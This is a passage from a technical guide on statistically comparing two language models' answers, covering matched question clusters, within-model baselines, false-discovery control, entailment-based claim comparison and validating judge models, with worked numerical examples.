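| Left after subtraction | | 0.03 | 0.12 |

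In case 1, the models are nearly as far apart on library fines as on coins, so most of the 0.16 probably reflects a general difference in how they answer questions about policy. In case 2, three quarters of the excess remains, so the models seem to differ in some way specific to coins. The investigator still has to read the answers to find out how.

Chance could explain a small remainder. If a single question's score is again typically off by 0.10, an average over 40 questions is off by about 0.016, and the difference between two such averages by about 0.022. A remainder of 0.03 is only slightly larger than that, while 0.12 is more than five times as large.

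To test the remainder, the program can randomly swap each coin question with its match, recalculate the gap, and repeat this thousands of times. This assumes the pairs are independent. *A Biological Evaluation of Six Gene Set Analysis Methods* repeats a warning from an earlier review that competitive tests that resample genes can be seriously wrong, because related genes don't vary independently. Questions in a cluster are also related. If the 40 coin questions are ten distinct questions in four wordings each, the error in the average could be about 0.03 instead of 0.016. The program should then swap all four wordings of a question together.

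A single matched group may be unusual, so it is better to build several. A flagged cluster with a score of 0.16 stands out if ten matched groups have excess distances between 0.02 and 0.07, but not if they range from 0.03 to 0.18.

### The effect of question type

*Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* shows how much the type of question can affect the similarity between models' answers. In the study, four chatbots (Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3, ChatGPT-5.1 and Gemini Flash 3) answered 44 questions about a research paper that described a simulation of shop staff. Descriptive questions asked what data the simulation used, explanatory questions asked why, and evaluative questions asked for a judgment on the reporting. The average similarity between models was 0.666 on descriptive questions, 0.474 on explanatory questions and 0.459 on evaluative questions.

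The researchers also put all the questions to DeepSeek eight times. Its answers varied in a similar way, with average similarities of 0.750, 0.551 and 0.586. As distances, the results are:

| Question type | Questions | Between models | Within DeepSeek | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 23 | 0.334 | 0.250 | 0.084 |
| Explanatory | 13 | 0.526 | 0.449 | 0.077 |
| Evaluative | 5 | 0.541 | 0.414 | 0.127 |

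Between-model distance is 0.207 higher for evaluative questions than for descriptive ones (0.541 − 0.334), although all the questions concern the same paper. Subtracting DeepSeek's within-model distance reduces this gap to 0.043. The same subtraction removes the whole gap between explanatory and descriptive questions. The study therefore supports measuring within-model distance first and also matching on question type, since the remaining 0.043 exceeds the 0.03 left in case 1 of the coin example.

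The exact figures are uncertain. The within-model distances come from one model, while the between-model distances cover all six pairs of the four models. Only five questions were evaluative, and all five were about the quality of the reporting, so their subject may account for part of the difference. The researchers caution that a similarity below 0.6 doesn't necessarily mean disagreement.

### Matches that mislead

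Matching on the wrong property can hide the difference an investigator is looking for. Suppose model A refuses 40% of the coin questions and model B refuses 5%. If the program matches on refusal rates, it may choose questions about elections, which the two models refuse at similar rates to the coin questions. The two groups would then have a similar excess distance, and the investigator might conclude that there is nothing special about coins, even though A's higher refusal rate on coin questions is the difference they were looking for.

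The remedy is to match on properties of the questions instead of the answers. For example, people can rate how sensitive each question is without seeing either model's response. If one model uses a table only when it writes about coins, matching on the tables in its answers would hide that habit, while matching on whether the question asked for a table would not. An investigator who is unsure whether refusal is part of the effect can build one group matched on refusal rate and one that isn't, and report both results.

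Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, matched on severity for a study in which refusal was the outcome. They wanted to know whether models developed in China refuse political requests in particular or are just more cautious in general. They compared 58 harmful political requests with 58 non-political ones of similar severity, using four Chinese and four American models, and calculated:

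(Chinese − American refusal rate on political requests) − (Chinese − American refusal rate on non-political requests)

The result was 18.4 percentage points. The researchers tried all 70 ways of labeling four of the eight models "Chinese", and 24.3% of them gave a result at least as large. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini changed the result to −0.9 points. Matching the questions well couldn't make up for having so few models. Comparing one Chinese model with one American model would be even weaker evidence about the two countries, although it could still show how those two models differ.

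In another experiment, Liu and colleagues matched requests much more closely, writing sets that were identical except for the city names and the word for the government. Each request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The Chinese models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China, and their refusal rates for the other two were statistically equivalent. Differences in question type or length can't explain this result.

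Pairs of questions that differ only in topic are the best match when the topic allows them. An investigator could compare "Should the country abolish its smallest coin?" with "Should the country abolish its smallest banknote?", as long as the difference being checked between the models is specific to coins. But many topics have no close substitute. Replacing "vaccine" with "bicycle" in a medical question would change the type of question as well as the topic.

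### Differences of the same size but another kind

Subtracting the matched group's excess compares only the sizes of the two differences. Two models' answers could differ mainly in what they recommend on questions about coins, and mainly in layout on questions about library fines. If these differences were equally large, the subtraction would give zero and the investigator would miss the disagreement about coins.

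The embeddings contain some information about the kind of difference. For each question, the program can subtract model B's mean embedding from model A's to get a difference vector, and average these vectors over many questions. The average reflects what usually separates the models, which is probably mostly style. Subtracting it from a cluster's difference vector leaves what is unusual about that cluster.

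Let the first number in a two-number embedding stand for layout and the second for the position taken. Suppose the average difference vector is (0.4, 0). The excess distance is half the squared length of the difference vector:

| | Difference vector | Excess | After subtracting (0.4, 0) | New excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.16 | (0, 0.4) | 0.08 |
| Library fines | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.13 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.01 |

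The gap between the two clusters grows from 0.03 to 0.07 because the usual difference in layout no longer hides the difference in position. Real embeddings don't keep layout and position in separate numbers, so the separation would be less clear.

The subtraction can also create a difference. On questions that require a one-word reply, the models may not differ in layout, and their difference vector might be (0, 0). After subtraction it would be (−0.4, 0), with an excess of 0.08. Averaging over the matched questions instead of all questions reduces this risk. Subtraction can also remove a real difference if the models consistently take opposing positions on many topics, for example because one is always more cautious. The average difference vector would then include that caution.

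### Clusters found separately in each model's answers

The term "matched clusters" has no settled meaning in this field. It could also refer to clustering each model's answers separately and then pairing the closest clusters across the two models. The paired clusters may contain different questions, which makes any difference between them hard to interpret.

Suppose each model has a cluster of 30 questions about money, and the two clusters share only 12 questions. Each cluster has 18 questions that the other lacks, so the overlap is 12 out of 48 different questions, or 25%. If model A's other 18 questions are about banknotes and model B's are about bank fees, the average answers will differ even if the models would say much the same about either subject.

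Comparing the models only on the 12 shared questions would remove this problem but would probably understate the difference. Those questions are in both clusters because the two models' answers to them resembled the same group of texts. It is better to compare both models' answers to all 48 questions, or to cluster the questions from the start.

### Testing on held-out questions

A flagged cluster's score is probably too high, because clusters reach the top of a ranking partly by chance. The investigator should therefore measure the excess distance again on held-out questions about the same topic, and measure the matched group again on held-out questions of its own. If the coin cluster falls from 0.16 to 0.11 while its matched group stays at 0.04, the better estimate of the remainder is 0.07, not 0.12.

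All answers to a question have to stay on the same side of the split. Pope and colleagues followed this rule because answers to the same question can be very similar, so dividing them would leak information between the two sides. Different wordings of a question should stay together for the same reason.

The program should assign held-out questions to clusters by their wording, not by the answers. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) shows how grouping data by the values being compared can produce a false difference between the groups. If someone sorts 100 random numbers and splits the list in the middle, the upper half will have a higher average than the lower half, even though there aren't two kinds of number. Splitting 100 new numbers at the same value would give the same false result. A clustering program makes such splits in many dimensions at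 once.

Gao and colleagues simulated 2,000 sets of points with no real groups, divided each set into three clusters, and used a standard test to compare two of the clusters. The test found differences far too often. This also happened when they formed the clusters on half of the points and tested the other half, because they assigned the new points to clusters by the same features they then tested. In real data from 107 penguins, the standard test found a difference between two clusters of the same species.

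Their corrected test considers only data sets that would have produced the same clusters, and calculates how often these would show a difference at least as large as the one observed. Chen and Witten (2022) developed a similar correction in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*. An investigator who clusters the questions and then tests distances between the answers doesn't need either correction, because the answers weren't used to form the clusters. The held-out questions are still necessary, though, because neither correction is designed to account for picking the highest scores from a long list.

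Held-out answers can also show whether a difference is specific to its topic. Pope and colleagues had a language model describe how two models' answers differed in each cluster. A second language model then used the description to judge which model wrote each held-out answer. The score is the chance that the second model would rank a random pair of answers correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

In one case, the researchers had edited ten facts in Llama 3 8B and used prompts from BOLD, a collection designed to bring out stereotypes. The descriptions that passed the test averaged 0.709 in their own clusters and 0.608 in the others, so they lost about half their advantage over guessing. In another, the researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on another model's step-by-step reasoning. The scores on prompts about personality were 0.740 and 0.686, so most of the difference was general.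 But the other clusters weren't matched by question type, so some of each drop may reflect the kind of question instead of the topic.

### Comparing a model with itself

To measure how often the procedure raises false alarms, the investigator can compare a model with itself. This requires twice as many answers from that model, for example ten per question instead of five. For each question, the program randomly labels five answers "model A" and the other five "model B". It then runs every step, including the ranking of the clusters, and any cluster it flags is a false alarm.

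Repeating this with 100 random divisions shows how high the top excess distance can get by chance. If it is below 0.05 in 95 of the 100 runs, an excess distance of 0.16 between two different models is very unlikely to come from sampling alone. The investigator should do this for both models, because one may vary more than the other. Similarly, *Toward a gold standard for benchmarking gene set enrichment analysis* shuffled the labels of leukaemia patients 1,000 times to measure how often each gene set test gave a false result.

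Pope and colleagues also compared two nearly identical models, Llama 2 7B and a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. In 135 categories of prompts about personality and values, no proposed difference passed their test. On the 50 BOLD clusters, an average of ten passed, because the altered model more often left factual sentences incomplete or got them wrong. The method found few differences where few were likely, but it could still detect some.

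Comparing a model with itself doesn't account for differences in style, so the investigator still needs matched clusters.

### Repeating the comparison with another embedding model

A difference might also come from a quirk of the embedding model. Embedding the same answers with a second model and ranking the clusters again is an easy check, because it requires no new answers. Kwon and Zou did this for their map of what models write about when given no topic, and the main areas stayed the same, with GPT-OSS still concentrated on science and technology and DeepSeek on religion. They judged this by looking at the map, so it is only rough evidence of stability.

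*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* tested whether answers changed when a request for a metaphor "about" time became a request for one "involving" time. The pooled answers became modestly more varied under both embedding models used. Another apparent change depended on a single combination of embedding model and number of clusters, and the paper calls it weak evidence. An investigator can likewise treat a flagged cluster as weak evidence if it drops out of the top of the ranking when the embedding model changes.

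If both embedding models flag a cluster, the result is more reliable, but the models may still share a weakness, such as giving a claim and its denial similar embeddings.

### Testing many clusters at once

If an investigator tests 20 clusters at the 5% level and the models don't differ on any of them, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 100 clusters, it is over 99%.

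The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of 20 clusters needs a p-value of at most 0.0025 to count as significant. This limits the chance of even one false alarm but misses many real differences. *Model Equality Testing* uses the correction to combine results from three sets of prompts.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Pope and colleagues used, is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. The program sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 1/20 of 5%, the second with 2/20 of 5%, and so on. It finds the last p-value that is within its limit and reports that cluster and all those before it. Suppose the six smallest of 20 p-values are:

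| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0050 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0075 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.0100 | No |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0125 | No |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.0150 | No |

If the other 14 p-values are all above 0.05, the investigator reports three clusters, compared with six without correction and one with the Bonferroni correction.

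The test needs enough shuffles to produce p-values as small as these limits. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, because the real labels count as one of the 100 arrangements. No cluster could meet the Bonferroni limit of 0.0025, however large its difference. With 9,999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001.

Held-out questions also reduce the number of tests. An investigator can use the first set of questions to choose the five most promising of 100 clusters, then test only those five against their matched groups on held-out questions. The correction then covers five tests instead of 100, so the Bonferroni limit rises from 0.0005 to 0.01.

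## Deciding whether two answers disagree

A flagged cluster that still stands out on held-out questions shows that the two models answer those questions differently. A person or a judge model has to read the answers to find out how they differ.

### Choosing which pairs to read

For each question, the investigator draws one answer at random from each model. If the two answers contradict each other on 30 of 100 questions, the true rate of contradiction is probably between 21% and 39%.

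The investigator also needs to read pairs from clusters the program did not flag, because a contradiction can go undetected when a claim and its denial have similar embeddings.

Most of the disagreements may be in unflagged clusters, because those contain more questions. Suppose the flagged clusters hold 60 of 2,000 questions, and the models contradict each other on 18 of those 60 (30%). If they also contradict each other on 2% of the other 1,940, that adds about 39 disagreements, more than twice as many as in the flagged clusters.

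Finding no contradictions in a small sample doesn't mean there are none in the rest. If the investigator reads the answer pairs for 200 random unflagged questions and finds no conflicts, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, or 29 of the 1,940 questions. A second sample, limited to questions that ask for a recommendation or a disputed fact, would probably turn up more conflicts for the same amount of reading. The investigator should report the rate from this sample separately because those questions aren't typical.

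### Entailment, neutrality and contradiction

Researchers commonly use three labels for the relation between a text and a claim. The text entails the claim if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the claim. It contradicts the claim if the two cannot both be true. Otherwise the relation is neutral. Take the text "The coin costs three cents to make and is worth one":

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
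| The coin costs more to make than it is worth. | Entailment |
| The mint makes a profit on each coin. | Contradiction |
| Charities collect many of these coins. | Neutral |

If one answer contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first, but one answer can entail another even if the second doesn't entail the first. For example, someone who knows only that the coin costs more than it is worth can't conclude that it costs three cents.

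Two texts have the same meaning if each entails the other. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) used this two-way test in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* to group ten answers to the same factual question. They compared the answers with an entailment model, which is trained to assign the three labels. One question was whose servant Launcelot Gobbo is in a Shakespeare play. "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" belong in one group, and "Jessica" in another. The model's input must include the question, because "Shylock" alone makes no claim.

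The two-way test is less useful for long answers. If one answer gives three reasons for abolishing a coin and another gives only two of those reasons, the longer answer entails the shorter one but not the reverse. The test then puts them in separate groups even though they don't conflict.

### Comparing answers claim by claim

A long answer makes many claims, and one label can't describe them all. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits answers into claims before comparing them. Its method, FiSCo, is designed to test whether a model gives different answers about, for example, men and women, but the same steps can be used to compare two models.

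The program lists the claims in answer A and checks each one against the whole of answer B. It labels a claim as entailed, neutral or contradicted, and then does the same for B's claims against A. The similarity score is a weighted average of the labels:

score = (α × entailed + β × neutral + γ × contradicted) / number of claims

In the initial setting, α is 1 and both β and γ are 0, so the score is the share of claims that the other answer supports. Xu and colleagues chose this setting to measure shared information. It gives a missing claim and a contradicted claim the same score, as these invented pairs show (γ is 0 throughout):

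| Pair | Entailed | Neutral | Contradicted | Score, β = 0 | Score, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two claims missing from the other answer | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| One conflict, counted from both sides | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Four claims missing from the other answer | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Raising β to 0.5 separates the first two pairs, but the third then has the same score as the conflict. Any weight below 1 has this problem, since enough omissions can add up to the same loss as a contradiction. An investigator looking for disagreements should report the three counts instead of the score.

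FiSCo then compares the similarities between two groups of answers with those inside each group, using Welch's t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages. With ten answers per group, there are 100 similarities between the groups and 90 within them. The test treats all 190 as independent, but they come from only 20 answers, and each answer affects 19 of them. A single odd answer can therefore make a difference look more certain than it is. A permutation test, which shuffles the model labels, avoids this problem.

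### Checking that two answers address the same point

Sometimes two answers don't conflict because they are about different things. In *Robusto-2*, Cespedes, Chincha and colleagues (2026) therefore used a judge model in two stages. They showed 20 short dashcam clips from Lima and New York to 20 people and ten vision-language models, which can answer questions about images and video. The judge, Qwen3-4B, first assessed whether two answers to the same question could be meaningfully compared. It then scored only the comparable pairs, as 2 for strong agreement, 1 for partial agreement, −1 for partial disagreement and −2 for strong disagreement.

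The judge found 85.0% of pairs comparable for factual questions, 83.7% for reasoning questions, and 79.1% for hypothetical questions, such as what would have had to happen for the driver to crash. In the coin example, this stage could remove a pair in which one answer is about the American cent and the other is about the British penny.

The investigator should count the pairs that the judge excludes as incomparable and read some of them, because they can contain real differences between the models. For example, if the question is whether to abolish a coin and one model explains how to abolish it, the judge may call the answers incomparable. It may also exclude pairs in which a model refuses to answer.

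Averages of the second-stage scores can be misleading too. The average is zero if half the pairs strongly agree and half strongly disagree, but also if half partially agree and half partially disagree. The share of pairs with each score is more informative.

### Measuring a stance over repeated answers

One pair of answers can't show what either model usually recommends. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) measured nine models' positions on disputed issues by asking about each issue repeatedly, in six neutral wordings. Their full set has 107 issues. Each prompt required a choice between two lettered positions, and a program searched the reply for the chosen letter.

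In 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue, the model chose the same side at least 95% of the time. On 21 issues, including whether golf is a sport, every model tested on the full set was this consistent. The models differed on other issues, such as whether Ronald Reagan was an effective president. All of them except Claude Opus 4 consistently said he was, while Opus 4's answers were evenly split.

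If an investigator compared one answer from Opus 4 with one from another model, their verdicts on Reagan would be opposite about half the time. But two answers from Opus 4 would also conflict about half the time, so the difference is that Opus 4 gives no consistent verdict, rather than that it consistently gives the opposite one.

The chance of a conflict within each model is therefore a necessary baseline. In the earlier example, model A recommended abolishing the coin in 70% of its answers and keeping it in 20%, while model B's shares were 40% and 50%. The chances that two random answers give opposite advice are:

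| Pair | Calculation | Chance of opposite advice |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from each model | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 | 43% |
| Two answers from A | 2 × 0.7 × 0.2 | 28% |
| Two answers from B | 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 40% |

The two models give opposite advice in 43% of pairs, but two answers from the same model also do so 34% of the time on average. Reporting only the 43% would make the models seem much more opposed than they are.

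Triedman and Shmatikov found that Anthropic's Claude models, Opus 4 in particular, often declined to take a position on controversial political questions. The refusal rate was 37.8% on legalising abortion, 68.9% on sanctuary cities and 83.3% on gun control. Leaving out refusals would base the gun control result on about a sixth of the replies, and the model could seem unanimous even though it rarely answered. Adding any arguments to the prompt, even balanced ones, greatly reduced refusals. The program recorded both refusals and unreadable replies as "Other", but an investigator should separate them because an unreadable reply may contain a clear position.

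Forcing a model to choose makes its answers easy to count, but it can produce a stance that the model wouldn't express freely. Triedman and Shmatikov cite an earlier finding that models' answers depend heavily on whether the prompt forces a choice. If the investigator has already collected free-text answers, a judge model can label each recommendation as "abolish", "keep", "no position" or "refusal". The share of answers with each label then describes what users would read.

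### How often the labels are wrong

A program that groups answers by meaning can create false differences between models by splitting answers that mean the same thing, or hide real differences by merging answers that mean different things.

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) used a judge model to group short factual answers. The judge saw one answer at a time with a list of existing group names, and either chose a name or created a new one. Matta and colleagues say such groupings are about 94% accurate and that the most common error is splitting long-winded refusals into separate groups. They take the 94% figure from Lamb and colleagues, who used an entailment model to form the groups in their main experiments, so it is uncertain how well the figure applies to judge models. If each answer had a 94% chance of being in the right group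 and the errors were independent, both answers in a pair would be in the right groups about 88% of the time.

In *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026), a small entailment model compared 297,463 pairs of short answers and merged 9,812 of them as having the same meaning. One person reviewed a random sample of 200 merged pairs and labeled 175 acceptable, 9 debatable and 16 (8%) clearly wrong. Ten of the wrong merges joined short names for different things, such as "kiwano" and "kiwi". A larger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The review covered only merged pairs, so it doesn't show how often the model failed to merge answers that meant the same thing.

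Numbers and dates cause further errors. Lamb and colleagues report that entailment models often fail to match "20" with "twenty", so they converted number words to digits first. Cespedes and colleagues left numerical ratings out of their judge's task because the judge often gave different scores to the same pair of numbers. An ordinary program can compare numbers reliably once the investigator has decided how large a gap matters.

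A group of answers can contain a contradiction even if each answer is compatible with the one it was compared with. For example, Chejarla's rule for dates treats a missing month or day as compatible with any month or day. "2000" is then compatible with both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, which contradict each other. A program that compares new answers only with "2000" can put all three in one group, so the investigator should compare the specific dates with each other.

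These figures are for short factual answers. Longer answers that interpret or advise are harder, as Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) found in *IDEAlign*. They showed experienced teachers three comments on the same maths lesson or student essay and asked which differed most in content. Some comments came from teachers and others from language models. The researchers then tested whether automatic methods picked the same odd one out as the experts. In these results, 0 is a perfect match:

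| Method | Maths lessons | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| Shared runs of words (BLEU) | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| Embeddings (OpenAI's ada) | 0.650 | 0.482 |
| Judge model (GPT-4.1) | 0.541 | 0.374 |

The judge came closest to the experts on both tasks, but the scoring put the embeddings at a disadvantage. The judge could pick a comment outright, while the researchers had to convert embedding similarities into probabilities. Suppose two comments have a similarity of 0.9 with each other and 0.6 with a third. The third is the odd one out, but the conversion gives it a probability of only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6), or 43%. If all the experts chose it, the distance between the model's probabilities and the experts' choices would be √(1 − √0.43), or about 0.59. An embedding model could make the right choice and still score worse than the judge's average of 0.541 for maths lessons.

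A separate test gives better evidence for using a judge model. Nam and colleagues rewrote two casually worded comments in a more formal style without changing their content. Similarity scores from five embedding models rose by 17% to 82%, while those from two judge models changed by 5% or less. Two comments are a very small sample, but the gap is large.

On the maths comments, the judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with the experts' majority choice in only 70.6% of the sets they found easy and 44.1% of those they found difficult. Guessing would give about 33%. Uncertainty among the experts may explain some of the disagreement on difficult sets, and newer judge models may do better. Nam and colleagues recommend using judge models to reduce human reading, not to replace it.

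The odd-one-out question can also help compare two models. The investigator shows the judge two answers from model A and one from model B in random order. If the models' ideas don't differ, the judge should pick B's answer about a third of the time. A much higher rate suggests that the answers differ in content, but it doesn't show whether they contradict each other.

### Checking the judge

Before relying on a judge model, the investigator can test it on a sample of pairs. Removing the models' names stops the judge from favouring a familiar one, and randomising the order of the answers stops a preference for one position from consistently favouring one model. The judge should also label each pair in both orders. Whether two answers contradict each other doesn't depend on which comes first, so a person should read any pair whose label changes. A model's style can still reveal which answer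 it wrote, but splitting the answers into plainly worded claims removes many of these clues.

Two people should then label some of the same pairs without seeing the judge's labels. Overall accuracy is a poor summary when contradictions are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs contain one, and the judge finds 40 of them but also flags 38 of the other 950 by mistake:

| | Judge: contradiction | Judge: no contradiction |
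|---|---|---|
| Real contradiction | 40 | 10 |
| No real contradiction | 38 | 912 |

The judge is right in 952 cases, or 95%, yet nearly half of the contradictions it reports are false. A judge that never reported a contradiction would also be 95% accurate. The human readers should therefore check pairs from both columns, so that they can estimate how many contradictions the judge misses (here 20%) and how many sound pairs it flags (4%). With those two rates, the investigator can correct the judge's total:

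true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In this example, the corrected share is (0.078 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04) = 0.05, which matches the true share. The correction is reliable only if the judge makes errors at similar rates on checked and unchecked pairs.

A second judge from another company can reveal whether the first favours models related to it. In the dashcam study, two of the ten models were built on Qwen models, as was the judge. The average agreement score between people and models was 0.218 with those two included and −0.004 without them. If every model had about the same number of scored pairs, the two related models must have averaged about 1.1, while the other eight averaged roughly zero. Cespedes and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent agreement came from the judge's relation to those two models. The two models may instead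 have really answered more like people, which a judge from another family could test.

Running the same judge twice is a weaker check, because it may repeat its mistakes. Chejarla found that when a model answered a question wrongly, another sample from the same model gave the same wrong answer 41% to 77% of the time, depending on the type of question. A model from another family did so 19% to 44% of the time. Judging pairs of answers is a different task, but the same pattern seems likely.

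Judges can agree and still be wrong. In Chejarla's tests, 5.4% of answers were wrong even when a model gave matching answers to two wordings of a question and a model from another family agreed. It makes sense to have a person read every pair on which the judges differ and a random sample of the pairs on which they agree.

### From two texts to a verdict

Suppose the question is again whether a country should abolish its smallest coin, and the investigator has drawn these two invented answers:

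- Answer A: "Yes, the country should abolish it. Each coin costs more to make than it is worth, and shops can round cash totals to the nearest five. Charities would lose some of the small change they collect."
- Answer B, under the heading "Recommendation" and with three bullet points: "Abolish the coin"; "Shops can round cash totals to the nearest five"; "The mint makes a small profit on each coin".

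The investigator removes the heading and bullet points and rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "Abolish it" becomes "The country should abolish its smallest coin". This takes out the difference in form, which the investigator records separately. Both answers address the same country and the same coin, so they are comparable. The next step is to check every claim against the whole of the other answer:

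| Claim | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The country should abolish the coin. | A | Entailed |
| The coin costs more to make than it is worth. | A | Contradicted |
| Shops can round cash totals. | A | Entailed |
| Charities would lose some small change. | A | Neutral |
| The country should abolish the coin. | B | Entailed |
| Shops can round cash totals. | B | Entailed |
| The mint makes a small profit on each coin. | B | Contradicted |

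Four of the seven claims are entailed, so FiSCo's initial setting gives a score of 4/7, or 0.57. The two contradicted claims contradict each other, so they are a single disagreement. The neutral claim is an omission, because B leaves out charities without denying that they would lose money.

Before recording a contradiction, a person should check that the two claims are about the same thing. If A included the cost of transporting coins and B counted only the metal and the minting, both claims could be true. Nothing in the answers suggests that A and B counted different costs, so the person should record that the models agree on the recommendation but disagree about the cost of the coin. Comparing only the answers' stances would have missed this disagreement, because both answers choose the same side.

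The investigator then reads the other answers to the same question. If the coin is made at a loss in all of A's answers and at a profit in all of B's, the models consistently disagree. If B mentions a profit in only one of five answers and a loss in the other four, the contradiction is probably an occasional mistake by B.

### The same considerations and opposite verdicts

Two answers can also agree on every fact and still recommend opposite actions. Suppose both say that a coin costs more to make than it is worth, that shops can round prices, and that charities would lose donations without it. Model A's answer might still recommend abolishing the coin, while model B's recommends keeping it.

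Methods based on overall similarity are likely to miss conflicting recommendations when the answers agree on most other claims. If each answer makes nine claims that the other supports and one recommendation that the other rejects, 18 of the 20 claims are entailed and FiSCo's initial setting gives a score of 0.9. The answers' embeddings would probably also be close together. Labeling recommendations separately from reasons would reveal the conflict.

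If model A recommends abolishing a coin and model B recommends keeping it, their answers may include the reason for the difference. A might describe the loss to charities as minor, while B calls it decisive. The models then disagree about how much that loss matters, and agreeing on the facts won't settle it. If neither answer states how much each reason matters, the investigator can ask both models the question again with one fact changed, for example that the government will compensate charities in full. If B now usually recommends abolishing the coin, its earlier recommendation probably depended on the loss to charities.

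This test needs many repeated answers, because models don't always respond to new information in the expected way. When Triedman and Shmatikov gave Llama 3.1 8B only arguments against a ban on TikTok, its support for the ban rose by 12.2%. On some issues, one-sided arguments didn't change a model's position.

The models may also reach opposite verdicts because they make different factual assumptions without stating them. Both might say that shops can round prices, while A assumes that shoppers would pay the same overall and B assumes that they would pay more. The investigator can ask both models whether shoppers would pay more. If their answers differ, they disagree about a fact, which someone could check against prices in countries that have already abolished a coin. If the models answer all such questions alike, they probably still disagree about how much each consideration should count.

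## How complete comparison methods perform in tests

Reading answers pair by pair is slow, so several research groups have built methods that compare two sets of answers, describe how the models differ, and test that description on new answers. The clearest evidence of how well these methods work comes from tests with planted differences, where researchers change a model in a known way and check whether the method finds the change.

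### VibeCheck

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method, and several later methods build on it. It looks for "vibes", scales on which two models' answers differ, such as formal to friendly. GPT-4o reads both models' answers to 20 prompts, five prompts at a time, and proposes scales. Two other models then act as judges and compare pairs of answers from a separate set. They record 1 if model A's answer is higher on the scale, −1 if model B's is higher, and 0 if there is no difference. Each judge compares every pair in both orders, and its score for a pair is 0 if its verdict depends on the order.

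The average of these scores shows how well a scale separates the models. If A's answer is friendlier in 50% of pairs and B's in 20%, the average is 0.30. The program drops any scale with an average below 0.05 and any on which the judges barely agree. It uses the remaining scales to predict which model wrote which answer. It then prompts GPT-4o with the pairs it predicted wrongly to get new scales.

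Dunlap and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 on real users' conversations. Using their scales, they identified the model with 80% accuracy and predicted which answer people preferred with 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama's answers were friendlier, funnier and more likely to include something controversial than GPT-4's.

In another test, the researchers compared GPT-3.5's answers with people's answers to the same questions. An earlier study had asked 200 readers to describe how the two differed. VibeCheck found most of the readers' ten observations but missed two: GPT-3.5 sometimes invented facts, and it kept to the literal question while people also picked up hidden meanings. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o missed these because they are weaknesses of GPT models. The first omission is serious for anyone looking for disagreements, since an invented fact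 can contradict a correct answer.

The cut-off of 0.05 is also low, because with 100 pairs and judges that always chose a side, the average for two identical models would typically differ from zero by about 0.10 by chance. Pope and colleagues object that VibeCheck's findings lack rigorous statistical validation, and they built their own method around a significance test.

### One statement per topic, tested blind

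In Pope and colleagues' method, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model for every cluster and writes a statement of up to 100 words, with instructions to describe content more than style. A cheaper model, Qwen3-Next-80B, then reads the statement and one held-out prompt with its answer, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of model 1 as opposed to model 2.

The method's score is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random answer from model 1 gets a higher rating than one from model 2. Ties count as half. Suppose three answers by model 1 get ratings of 80, 60 and 40, and three by model 2 get 70, 30 and 20. Model 1's answer has the higher rating in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value well below 0.5 suggests the statement has the two models reversed. The method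 rejects such statements, even though they are also evidence of a difference.

A useless statement's measured AUC typically differs from 0.5 by about 1/√(3N), where N is the number of rated answers. That is 0.065 for 80 answers and 0.029 for 400. Because the method tests many statements at once, it also controls the false discovery rate. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured false discovery rates of 40% to 95% for language-model methods without such a control. Adding one removed 36% of the true discoveries on average.

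A statement costs about nine US cents to write and test, so an investigator can afford hundreds. To save money and memory, Pope and colleagues cut the answers off at 112 tokens, which is fewer than 100 words of ordinary English, so their results don't cover anything a model says later in a long answer, including a recommendation at the end.

### Planted personas

Pope and colleagues planted differences by telling one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to answer like a particular kind of person, such as a believer in Hinduism, a supporter of gun rights or someone interested in music. The other copy got no such instruction. Both copies then said whether they would make statements from 36 categories, one for each persona. The researchers counted only the 35 categories that did not match the planted persona, and ran the test four times per persona with new prompts.

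On average, 34.6 of the 35 statements about the models' differences passed the significance test. In every run, a judge model marked at least one of them as naming the planted persona. This standard is lenient because each run had 35 chances to meet it. If no statement were right, a judge that wrongly accepted 5% of statements would still find at least one match in 83% of runs (1 − 0.95³⁵).

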